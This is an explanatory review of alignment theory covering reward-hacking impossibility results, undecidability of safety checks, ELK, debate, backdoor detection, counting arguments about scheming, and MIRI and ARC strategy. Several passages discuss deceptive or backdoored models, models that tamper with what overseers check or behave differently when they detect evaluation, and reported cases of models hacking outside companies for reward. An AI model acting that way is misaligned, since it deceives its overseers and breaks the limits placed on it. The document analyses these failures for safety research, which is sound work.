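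The proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes the corresponding action in each state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies in which scores rise. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. Such a change is always possible from a policy that gives every action some probability, because its frequencies can shift slightly in any direction. It is also possible among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help.

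The theorem covers every finite environment and makes no assumption about training, so it shows only that a harmful switch exists, not that training would make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a conflict, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change.

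Developers can avoid this problem in several ways. They can restrict the system to a finite set of policies, for which a useful unhackable proxy always exists, though they still have to find it. For example, a proxy that rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning the other two rooms. Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, or use the reward only to train a policy that they then check before deployment.

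Another way around the impossibility is to weaken the requirement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a policy that developers already have and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking means that optimising the proxy gives a worse true reward than the starting policy did. If the robot currently cleans 1.5 rooms on average, optimising the attic-and-bedroom proxy does not count as hacking, because a robot that maximises it cleans at least two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict and gives a proof that its own repaired rewards avoid hacking under it.

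The 2022 theorem still matters for specifying narrow tasks safely, because a reward for one task is a proxy for everything else people care about. That proxy will be hackable unless something limits the policies or the optimisation.

### Deciding what an arbitrary program will do

Developers could instead check the finished system. The oldest obstacle to this is Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

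Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, made a similar argument about harm. Their proof that no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will harm people goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose there is a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program *T*. Write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
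3. The new program is harmful exactly if *T* finishes, so the checker can determine whether any program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. If one could, somebody could write a program that asks it about itself and then does the opposite.

For example, let *T* search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians don't know whether one exists, so nobody knows whether a program that runs this search and then deletes a hospital's records would ever delete them.

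*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that this proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Developers choose which programs to build, and they can use a checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe. Such a checker never passes a harmful program, but it rejects some harmless ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that no checker can classify every program correctly.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues conclude that alignment should be a guaranteed property of an AI's architecture. Developers would build systems only from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Such operations are difficult to find because a neural network mostly adds and multiplies numbers, which is neither aligned nor misaligned.

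Melo and colleagues also want a constraint that makes the system reach a final state after finitely many steps. Many current models already meet this condition for a single output. For example, a model that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 and outputs one more always halts. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, because somebody could in principle check it by running it on every input. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, far too many to check in practice. The limits on detecting backdoors also apply to networks that always halt. In 2025, cryptographers proved under standard assumptions that filters with much less computing power than the model they guard can't reliably block every harmful output.

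Limiting the time a check must cover helps more. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an arbitrary agent, possibly modified by an attacker, will ever cause a catastrophe. However, a randomised procedure can certify in polynomial time that an agent is safe over a polynomial number of steps. Developers would then repeat the check every few thousand tokens instead of relying on a single check.

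### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) also studies how much communication alignment requires. The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages. They agree if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

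Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every communication protocol needs at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The idea is to count messages. Suppose one agent knows a number between 0 and 1 and another has to name it to within ε. *b* bits allow only 2^*b* possible messages, and each leads to a guess that covers a range of width 2ε. Success with probability 1 − δ therefore requires 2^*b* × 2ε to be at least 1 − δ, so *b* must be at least log₂[(1 − δ)/(2ε)]. Nayebi (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds up this minimum over every pair of agents and every objective.

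If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, each pair needs about 5.6 bits per objective:

| Objectives | Agents | Pairs of agents | Minimum communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 557 bits (70 bytes) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4,950 | 28 million bits (3.4 megabytes) |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 499,500 | 2.8 trillion bits (350 gigabytes) |

These numbers are small for computers, though large for people answering questions. Nayebi nevertheless concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that the result limits "alignment itself", not just particular methods. The bound supports these conclusions only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of the world. If each state consisted of 100 yes-or-no facts, there would be about 10³⁰ objectives. Nobody knows whether human values require so many, and the number could be much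 smaller if a few principles generate most of those values.

A stronger bound is on the order of *MN*²[*D*ν + log(1/ε)] bits, where *D* is the number of states and ν is the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe each state and ν is 0.1, two agents with a single objective would need something like 10²⁹ bits. But this bound covers a narrower class of protocols, in which the agents first construct shared starting beliefs and no single message changes their views by more than a fixed factor per bit. The term with *D* also disappears if the agents start with the same beliefs. Nayebi gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, though the communication it needs also grows in proportion to *D*.

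One reader objected that a language model may learn most of human values from its training text, which can contain around 10¹⁵ bits. People might then only have to point the model to the right part of what it knows. Nayebi replied that pointing the model there already requires settling the same ambiguities, so the bound applies wherever developers obtain the bits. The reader answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both are right, because the theorem counts bits without measuring how hard they are to obtain. It is therefore a weak guide to how much work people would have to do.

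To avoid this problem, Nayebi recommends keeping the list of objectives short. *Core Safety Values* proposes five, in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off-switch accessible, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent may never trade an earlier objective for a later one. A critic objected that an agent that cares about the distant future would never get to the later objectives, because some action could always make the first one slightly more secure. Nayebi answered that the safety objectives concern only the agent's next step. The critic accepted that this works mathematically but doubted that anyone knows how to train an AI to be short-sighted in this way.

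### Using a proof and its refutation by turns

One could object that each of these theorems rules out only things nobody needs. For instance, developers don't need a checker for every conceivable program, or a proxy that survives every possible change of policy. This objection is largely right about Rice's theorem. It is less convincing about Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that a learner can't work out what people want unless somebody supplies an assumption, and shows what kind of assumption is needed. Without that result, developers might expect a powerful enough learner with enough data about people to succeed on its own.

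Computer scientists who study networks of cooperating machines have long worked with results like these. Lynch (1989) surveyed more than 100 of them in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* and described how researchers find them. She advised against working only on an impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible. Her own intuitions about whether a task was possible were wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues alternated between looking for a proof and looking for an algorithm, switching whenever they got stuck.

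In one case *n* programs had to take turns using a resource, communicating only through a single shared variable, and no program could be left waiting forever. Lynch's team tried to prove that the variable needs at least *n* possible values, since it seemed obvious that with fewer, not every program could record its presence. Their attempts failed for reasons that suggested what a working algorithm would have to look like, and they then found one that uses only about *n*/2 values. The algorithm wasn't practical, but it stopped them from trying to prove something false.

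The alternation also works the other way, when the reason one algorithm fails turns out to apply to all of them. In debate, the problem of obfuscated arguments led to the lower bound for sensitive arguments, so designers now know to look for less sensitive arguments instead of better debate rules.

ARC's builder-breaker game resembles Lynch's method, but Lynch stresses that an impossibility proof makes no sense without a rigorous description of the problem, which ARC's game lacks. Defeating many proposals in the game doesn't show that the next one will fail. A formal statement can also be too strong. Lynch gives the example of requiring a system to grant a resource whenever someone asks, without requiring anyone to return it. This is trivially impossible, and the proof is a sign that the statement needs correcting.

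Impossibility results, like positive worst-case guarantees such as the debate theorems, can hold for systems of any architecture. They are also more durable, because they don't depend on anyone using a particular training method. A positive guarantee loses its practical value when people abandon the safe method it covers for a much cheaper unsafe one. But impossibility results are conditional, and people often remember their conclusions without the assumptions.

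Lynch gives an example from computer networks. She and two colleagues proved that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over an unreliable channel using a limited number of packet headers. The proof assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs in the best case, which looked like a technicality. While they were trying to remove that assumption, other researchers found a protocol that works with finitely many headers and has no such limit. It gets slower with every message, so it has no practical use, but it showed that the theorem holds only under the assumption.

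## Whether ignoring how neural networks learn makes the problems too hard

Nearly all the progress on these problems came after researchers added an assumption or accepted a weaker guarantee. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is still unsolved in its original form.

| Problem | What the guarantee has to cover | What made it tractable | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | every plausible predictor | nothing so far | no guarantee |
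| ELK experiments | one trained model at a time | questions whose answers researchers can check | a success rate for that model |
| Amplification | any learner with low regret | a limit on the harm from one decision | average loss that shrinks over time |
| Debate | any dishonest opponent | a stable argument for the truth | a minimum chance of catching each false answer |
| Backdoor detection | every attacker and every function in a class | a random trigger and a class that is easy to learn | detection of sufficiently rare backdoors |
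| Mechanistic estimation | every setting of the weights | random weights, or advice recorded during training | an average error no larger than sampling's, proved only for some random networks |
| Ideal agents | every computable world | unlimited computing power | the best average reward under a chosen prior |
| Regret bounds | every environment in a class | resets, or an adviser who avoids fatal mistakes | average regret that shrinks to zero |
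| Impossibility theorems | every method of a stated kind | exact premises | proof that these methods fail |

### When a weaker guarantee is still worth having

One way to judge a weaker guarantee is to imagine the failure that prompted the worry, such as the purchasing AI turning dishonest after training. The guarantee's assumption should still hold in that case, and developers should be able to check that it does without first solving the original problem.

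A limit on harm can pass this test. If the payment system rejects any purchase over $100, one bad purchase costs at most $100, whatever the AI has learned. Developers can inspect the payment system, but they also have to check that the AI can't raise its own limit.

Whether an average-case guarantee holds depends on who picks the cases. ARC's "train and explain" proposal averages over the random choices in training, which developers make with a random number generator, so a model can't pick the training run it comes from. The backdoor game averages over triggers, but a deceptively aligned model would choose when to misbehave, so the guarantee may fail in those cases. The theorem about estimating random networks averages over weights that training would almost never produce, so it doesn't cover trained networks.

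Advice works similarly. ARC's estimator can accept an explanation without proof because developers run the algorithm that writes it, but it couldn't accept one from the model being tested. In debate, anyone can check the stability condition from the argument itself by counting how many of the 600 drug studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion.

The assumption of a trusted adviser is the hardest to justify. Kosoy's theorem requires the adviser to judge well in every state, including those in which somebody has deceived her. Watching her in ordinary situations doesn't show how she would behave when deceived.

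*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a post about ARC's game, suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before the case for safety fails. Suppose a developer relies on three assumptions and has three arguments, each using a different pair of them. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. Each guarantee in the table is a single argument, so however convincing it is, all of its assumptions have to hold.

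### A theory that ignored structure

Machine learning theory gives a reason to be cautious about guarantees that cover every possible model. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the classical theory with the example of a shopper predicting from a mango's colour and softness whether it will be good. The shopper can plot past mangoes on a chart and separate the good from the bad with a straight line, or with a curve that winds around every bad one. A flexible enough curve fits any set of past mangoes, so a perfect fit is poor evidence about the next one.

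The theory measures the flexibility of a whole class of rules, such as all straight lines, and calls it the capacity of the class. For yes-or-no labels the measure is the VC dimension, which also limits backdoor detection. Suppose the examples are independent and come from the same source as future cases. If the capacity is finite and there are enough examples, this holds with high probability:

|error on the examples − error on new cases| ≤ ε for every rule in the class

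Theorists call this uniform convergence. Like Christiano's goal for alignment, it is a single guarantee for every model that could result, regardless of how the learner picks its rule.

A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, and for modern networks the bounds based on capacity are so loose that they give no information. An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed why. The researchers replaced the labels on a standard collection of images with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". With the same training settings, the networks learned the random labels perfectly. On new images their error rate was 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

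These networks can therefore represent functions that fit every training image but are useless on everything else. A guarantee that covers every function a network can represent must cover these too, so it can't be helpful. Yet the same kind of network classifies new images well when trained on the true labels. The classical bounds were correct but couldn't explain this success, which depends on which of the many fitting functions training finds.

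A similar question arises for ELK, because ARC showed that a human simulator fits the training labels but not that gradient descent would find one.

### Turner's objection to the builder-breaker game

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this objection in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Suppose developers take a network that has learned to imitate people and reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker proposes that the network learns to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that when this training begins, the network would have a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, so the first updates would strengthen the connection between diamonds and actions. Once the network earns the reward this way, gradient descent has little left to correct, so a reward-seeking circuit might never develop.

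Turner accepted that he might be wrong, but he believed experiments could narrow the uncertainty. He complained that people who play the game tend to treat a counterexample as final, and that after several rounds they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He wanted them to ask which training settings would make the counterexample true or false.

The post's author replied that the builder is free to argue that a counterexample is improbable, or to test it. The author had also explained that, in giving a counterexample, the breaker claims only that a reward signal can't rule out agents that pursue that signal, not that trained agents will do so.

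They disagreed most about how far experiments on today's networks apply to much more capable ones. The author doubted that such tests would settle the matter. The author also argued that a large enough network might contain the beginnings of a reward-seeking circuit from the start, so the training updates would have to favour the intended circuit. Turner answered that this argument would rule out every possible training signal.

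Part of the dispute was about simplicity. Turner expected gradient descent to move towards the diamond circuit partly because it is simpler. The author said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive models. But the usual measures don't seem to do this, because the shortest program that accounts for a lot of data about the world may well contain a model of the world, including the training process.

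### Counting the ways a model could go wrong

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised a related argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith. The argument is that a scheming model could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs quite specific goals. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so training will probably produce one.

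Belrose and Pope replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise. Their example is a network that trained on 992 four-digit addition problems and learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right.

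Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on images outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training images and no better than chance on new ones. Some had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of new images right. Ordinary training therefore found a good solution even though there were bad ones nearby.

Belrose and Pope argue that what researchers know about training also points against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. In the ELK contest, ARC found a counterexample to the similar idea that an honest reporter's answers change gradually. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

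Their critics answered that they should have counted networks instead of functions. Training searches over settings of the weights, and a simple function leaves many weights free to take any value, so far more networks compute a simple function than a complicated one. Counting networks correctly predicts that they generalise, but it may still predict that they end up with goals people don't want.

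A later reviewer of the essay was not persuaded by this repair and cited a video game experiment. An agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although astronomically many other rules also fit those episodes. Another commenter replied that this agent was far too simple to scheme, and argued that for a system that can plan, every goal fits the training data, because behaving well in training is the best way to achieve any goal later. The commenter conceded that deception takes extra computation, which gives honest models an advantage, though perhaps a tiny one.

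A forum post of May 2026, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, explains why counting can't settle the matter. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are picked at random, 1/2 if the chord crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random. In the comments, the post's author gave a biological example. Most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse probably produce something without legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

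This dispute is about how likely training is to produce a bad model. Belrose and Pope weaken the reason for worrying about the builder-breaker game's counterexamples, because the human simulator could be as rare in practice as a network that fits its training data and fails everywhere else. They don't refute the counterexamples, because the game involves no claim about how likely such a model is.

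### Concepts that any learner might share

Some alignment researchers hope that the structure of the world will help. John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because some summaries are useful to almost any learner. A diamond contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict its effects on anything far away, a learner needs only a few facts, such as where the diamond is and how heavy it is. Those facts would be useful to a person, a transformer and a system of some future design.

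If the hypothesis is true, severe ontology mismatch should be rare. The rule that translates the predictor's variables into "the diamond is in the vault" would be short, so a complexity penalty would favour the honest reporter over the human simulator. The hypothesis concerns the world and all learners in it, so a researcher could assume it without giving up on algorithm-agnostic results. *My research methodology* allows this kind of explicit assumption when every algorithm seems bound to fail.

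However, it would not solve ELK. ARC describes ontology identification as a crucial sub-problem of ELK. "People think the diamond is in the vault" could also be a natural concept, since it is useful for predicting people. If a predictor has both this concept and "the diamond is in the vault", a reporter could easily read off either one, and the labels on easy questions would fit both.

ARC doesn't expect the messiness of real networks to help either. Christiano explained in *My research methodology* that he had not seen any alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, such as a readable neuron, but less likely to be understandable in every part. He expected schemes that fail on simple reasoning to fail on complicated reasoning too.

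This reply is stronger for some purposes than for others. Messiness makes it harder to show that a network contains no deceptive plan, because developers need to understand every part that could hold one. But it could help them find out where the diamond is, since they need only one part that reliably represents its location.

### General bounds that do explain deep learning

The failure of the classical bounds doesn't mean that only theories of neural networks can explain neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that bounds that theorists have had for decades already account for the surprising results. These bounds give every rule its own guarantee. Before seeing any data, the theorist gives each possible rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies:

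error on new cases ≤ error on the *n* examples + √[(ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*n*]

For finitely many rules of equal weight, this guarantee becomes the textbook uniform bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. It is stronger if the learner finds a rule that already had a high weight.

Wilson gives more weight to rules with short descriptions. To get a guarantee for a trained network, one compresses it and measures the size of the file. For a million labelled images in ten classes and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

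| Size of the compressed network | Largest gap between error on new images and error in training |
|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 6 percentage points |
| 100,000 bits | 19 percentage points |
| 1 million bits | 59 percentage points |
| 3.3 million bits | over 100, so no guarantee |

A network that has memorised random labels for these images falls in the last row, because the labels alone contain about 3.3 million bits of information and cannot be compressed further. A network of the same design that has learned real patterns may compress to much less. The bound therefore distinguishes between two networks that the classical theory treats alike.

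The bound applies to any kind of learner, and Wilson argues that the puzzling behaviour isn't specific to neural networks. He fits data using a polynomial with powers up to 150, penalising high powers more than low ones. The polynomial gives sensible curves for structured data but can also fit pure noise exactly. A theory can apparently leave out the architecture and still explain the results, as long as it includes the learner's bias towards certain solutions.

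Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a trained model. They argue that no theorem connects properties such as a short description to good performance on new cases, so these explanations rest on a substantial unstated assumption. Wilson's bound isn't such a theorem, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, and a complicated rule given a high weight would get an equally good guarantee. Short descriptions help only because gradient descent tends to find networks that compress well, and the bound doesn't explain why it does.

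A more serious limitation for ELK is that the bound covers only average error on new cases from the same source as the training examples. A human simulator makes no mistakes on easy questions, so the bound could guarantee very low error on further easy questions. But it doesn't cover thefts that nobody can detect, because they come from a different source.

### Whether training favours honest models

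The worst-case and structural views therefore both raise the empirical question of whether training tends to produce honest models when dishonest ones fit the data equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that a method can be guaranteed to work only if it has some bias of this kind.

Little of the evidence bears directly on this question. The 2023 experiments on "quirky" models come fairly close. Probes in the models' middle layers usually tracked the truth, even though predicting the model's output would also have fitted the training data. This suggests that an honest probe is often easy to find, but that it depends on which layer is probed.

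The experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't test what training produces when honest and dishonest answers earn the same reward. Researchers trained models to keep a secret, deny a belief or call flawed code secure, and the censored Chinese models learned their false answers from their developers. These results show that training can produce dishonest answers when it rewards them.

The code-security models would suit a direct test. Researchers could train a reporter only on code that the weak overseer judges correctly, then ask it about flaws that the overseer misses. They could repeat this with networks of different sizes to measure how often training produces the honest reporter and whether that changes with scale. The result would apply only to networks like the ones they tested.

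### Two precedents from computer science

Computer scientists have learned both to distrust worst-case analysis and to rely on it. Many companies use linear programming to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. The most famous method, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed plans, improving the plan as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it visits every corner, and with 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ corners. On practical problems, though, the simplex method usually finishes within a few steps per constraint.

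Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the difference about 30 years later with smoothed analysis. They start with the worst possible problem, add a little random noise to its numbers and work out the average running time. For one version of the simplex method, they proved that this average grows only polynomially with problem size. The bad problems depend on exact numbers, and measurements of real costs and quantities always contain some error.

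In cryptography, by contrast, an assumption that seemed to give attackers an unrealistic amount of help turned out to be nearly true. Around 1990 cryptographers began to define security against an attacker who can choose encrypted messages and see them decrypted. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that many web servers gave attackers something close to this ability, because they revealed whether an encrypted message had the right format. An attacker could decrypt a recorded session by sending about a million altered messages, basing each one on the previous responses. Random errors would almost never produce that sequence of messages.

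Cryptographers don't ask for security in every case. The user picks a key at random, and an attacker who happens to guess it will succeed. Their security definitions let the attacker choose everything except the defender's random numbers. ARC's proposal to average over the randomness in training follows the same pattern.

Which precedent fits alignment depends on whether something is searching for the failure, the distinction Shlegeris drew. An AI that searches for highly rated plans resembles the attacker, so a worst-case guarantee over its plans is reasonable. Gradient descent doesn't resemble the attacker, so a worst-case guarantee over networks may be as pessimistic as judging the simplex method by the Klee–Minty problems. For example, the guarantee would have to cover networks with undetectable backdoors, which somebody has to construct carefully.

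The human simulator is a harder case because it doesn't depend on exact numbers. It fits the labels whenever people produce them from observations, and adding noise to the predictor wouldn't change that. Noise could affect only how often training finds the simulator, and researchers would have to measure that effect.

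## How the formulations have fared as AI methods changed

A result can outlast the AI methods of its time in three senses. It can stay true, it can stay relevant because its assumptions still describe the systems people build, and it can be ready when developers need it. Suppose somebody proved in 2016 that a procedure catches every forged paper invoice. The proof would still be true today, but it wouldn't help a company that receives only electronic invoices, or one that receives paper invoices if the procedure takes a year for each.

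### Truth

New AI methods can't make a theorem false. Theorems in this field have failed because of mathematical mistakes. For example, an early debate theorem used the wrong definition of stability.

Informal plans have changed much more. ARC stated the latent-knowledge problem in 2021, but its plan for solving it has since moved from penalising bad reporters to explaining why a network behaves as it does, and then to beating random sampling.

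### The 2016 bet on neural networks

How relevant a formulation is depends on what kind of AI people build. In November 2016 Christiano argued that alignment researchers should prepare for what he called prosaic AI, which could match people without any new insight into how intelligence works. He imagined a large neural network for fast, intuitive thinking, connected to simple machinery for memory and attention and trained by reinforcement learning. He thought there was more than a 10% chance that people would build human-level AI this way.

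Nobody knew the details of such a system, but Christiano thought this mattered less than it seemed. Suppose the right alignment method depends entirely on which of several designs succeeds, and the most likely design has a 40% chance. Researchers who bet on that design have a 60% chance of wasting their effort, so knowing the successful design in advance would make them at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive. He added that any plausible approach that worked regardless of the unknown details would be a big accomplishment.

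In 2026 he wrote that the essay describes the present well. He also suspected that AI would change less on the way to broadly superhuman systems than it had in the previous ten years. He is judging his own forecast, but it was fairly specific and predated the transformer. He thinks, however, that the essay put too much weight on new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he now believes should be the large majority of alignment work.

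The formulations survived large changes in architecture over those ten years, but this was a mild test of their durability because developers still train neural networks by gradient descent. Nobody has seen how the formulations would fare under a new paradigm.

Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC's agenda describes "how to align AI systems in the current paradigm" and can't guarantee that all future systems will be aligned. ARC's "train and explain" statement is broader than the agenda because it formally covers any training algorithm. It would still apply if someone invented a very different way of learning, but researchers would have to find a new explaining algorithm for that way of learning.

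### The formulations and today's agents

In 2026 developers are building agents out of language models. These agents write code, use tools and carry out long tasks, and they match some formulations better than others:

| Formulation | The system it describes | How a language-model agent differs |
|---|---|---|
| ELK | a network that predicts camera footage, and a planner that searches for highly rated plans | one network both writes text and chooses actions |
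| AIXI | an agent that maximises its total reward until its last cycle | training rewards success on one task at a time |
| Debate | two models that argue to win a judge's verdict | the agent mostly acts, and a judge may see only the result |
| Mechanistic estimation | a network with fixed weights and a known source of inputs | the agent also depends on tools, notes and the internet |
| Regret bounds with resets | an environment that returns to its starting state | some actions have effects outside the test environment |

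The ELK story fits newer AI agents less well, because they may contain less hidden knowledge for a reporter to find. The vault's predictor has to track the theft to get the video right, but an agent can delete a log file without predicting what the log's owner will see.

But the incentive in the story looks more realistic than it did in 2021. Christiano points out that developers penalise the bad behaviour they notice. This could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid being caught. A powerful enough model of this kind would gain from tampering with whatever its overseers look at, as the vault's AI does.

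AIXI has become more relevant for a similar reason. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes that developers train agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. It had long seemed possible in theory that this would lead agents to undermine human control, and he thinks recent incidents suggest the danger is real. Elsewhere he gives the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward.

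AIXI plans for its whole life, though, whereas Christiano describes current systems as obsessed with the task in front of them. They would take over only if doing so helped with that task. He thinks an AI with ambitious long-term goals could be more dangerous while looking better behaved, because it would pass every evaluation to be deployed widely. Reward maximisation describes such a system poorly, and ARC's backdoor game, in which a model behaves well until a rare signal arrives, describes it better.

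In the 2020 tests of debate, people still had to play the debaters. Language models can now argue in ordinary language, so researchers can run the game with AI debaters, as the theorists intended. It is still unknown whether training brings the debaters close to optimal play.

Estimators that work from a network's weights leave out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. In a 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture argued that a model that can take notes on the internet may store information there, where tools that read only the network would miss it. ARC has an untested plan to learn facts about the outside world using the same kind of flexible representations that machine learning uses. The plan would also have to cover tools, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct answers.

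One reader of Christiano's 2026 post asked whether ARC's approach would work for AIs that keep learning after release. Presumably the explaining algorithm would have to keep running as long as the model keeps changing.

Guarantees that rely on resets or low stakes have a more immediate problem, because resetting a test environment does not undo a break-in elsewhere. Another reader complained that developers supervise their best models so poorly in test environments that it took weeks to notice the models hacking several outside companies.

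### A requirement from 2016 that held up

In 2016 MIRI was looking for solutions that would still work on much more capable machine-learning systems, rather than ones that would survive a change of method. Taylor et al. (2016) considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy.

Worst-case formulations rule out safety tests that work only if the model does not detect that it is being tested, since the breaker in ARC's game can always suppose that it does. Christiano says that AI systems are already fully aware when somebody is evaluating them. If he is right, any developer who relied on such tests has lost their protection.

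### Readiness and MIRI's change of course

MIRI judged most clearly that theory would not be ready in time. In 2013 it began to focus on agent foundations, the research behind *Embedded Agency* and logical induction. In 2017 it moved its main effort to research that involved more engineering. By the end of 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this newer research had "largely failed".

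Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, put policy and communications ahead of research in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had come to think alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before smarter-than-human AI arrived. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a late 2023 poll its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. According to a footnote, one staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term.

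Later in 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, a staff member explained that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this work to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that it existed. A commenter objected that the point of halting AI development is to use the extra time for this kind of research.

This is a strong objection if a halt is likely to last. Several former team members applied for grants through a new network called AFFINE, which received relatively little money. Individuals were still applying for funding separately.

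MIRI's decision was about time and money, and doesn't show that any of the theorems is wrong or useless. MIRI told the forum user Roko that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI (2025) says that in its governance work it now looks for ways to halt superintelligence development and tries to interest policymakers in them. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the institute missed its $6 million target but then received $2.9 million from one donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. So donors are still willing to fund the institute that did much of the early theory, but mainly for other work.

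### Who works on these problems, and who uses the results

ARC has kept working on theory with very few people. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, describes ARC's agenda as aimed at the worst case and estimates that one to ten people work on it full time. One ARC researcher called ARC's theoretical progress in 2025 the fastest since 2022. Christiano expected ARC to grow rapidly and was hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible. He was also spending one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board to help oversee safety.

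The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is the clearest example of official interest. Its researchers wrote the safety case for debate, so public money pays for at least some work on these formulations. However, that safety case was only a sketch for an imaginary company. ARC's contest with AIcrowd may produce better estimators, but for random networks that nobody would deploy.

Developers already have other tools, but these offer no guarantees. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents develop fixes for ten known alignment failures. The best fixes greatly reduced those failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

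This is much closer to something a company can use than any worst-case theorem. But it covers failures that people had already identified and could measure, and a 4.7-fold increase in model size is small compared with the change that worries ARC. Faster empirical research raises the standard a theoretical method must meet to be worth adopting, but it doesn't remove the case for theory.

### How likely the theory is to be needed, and to work

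Christiano's case for ARC rests on the possibility that ordinary methods will stop working. He distinguishes this from the chance that ARC succeeds:

| Who | What might happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| Christiano, 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its work obsolete | about 10% |
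| Matolcsi, 2025 | ARC's ambitious agenda works | about 0% |

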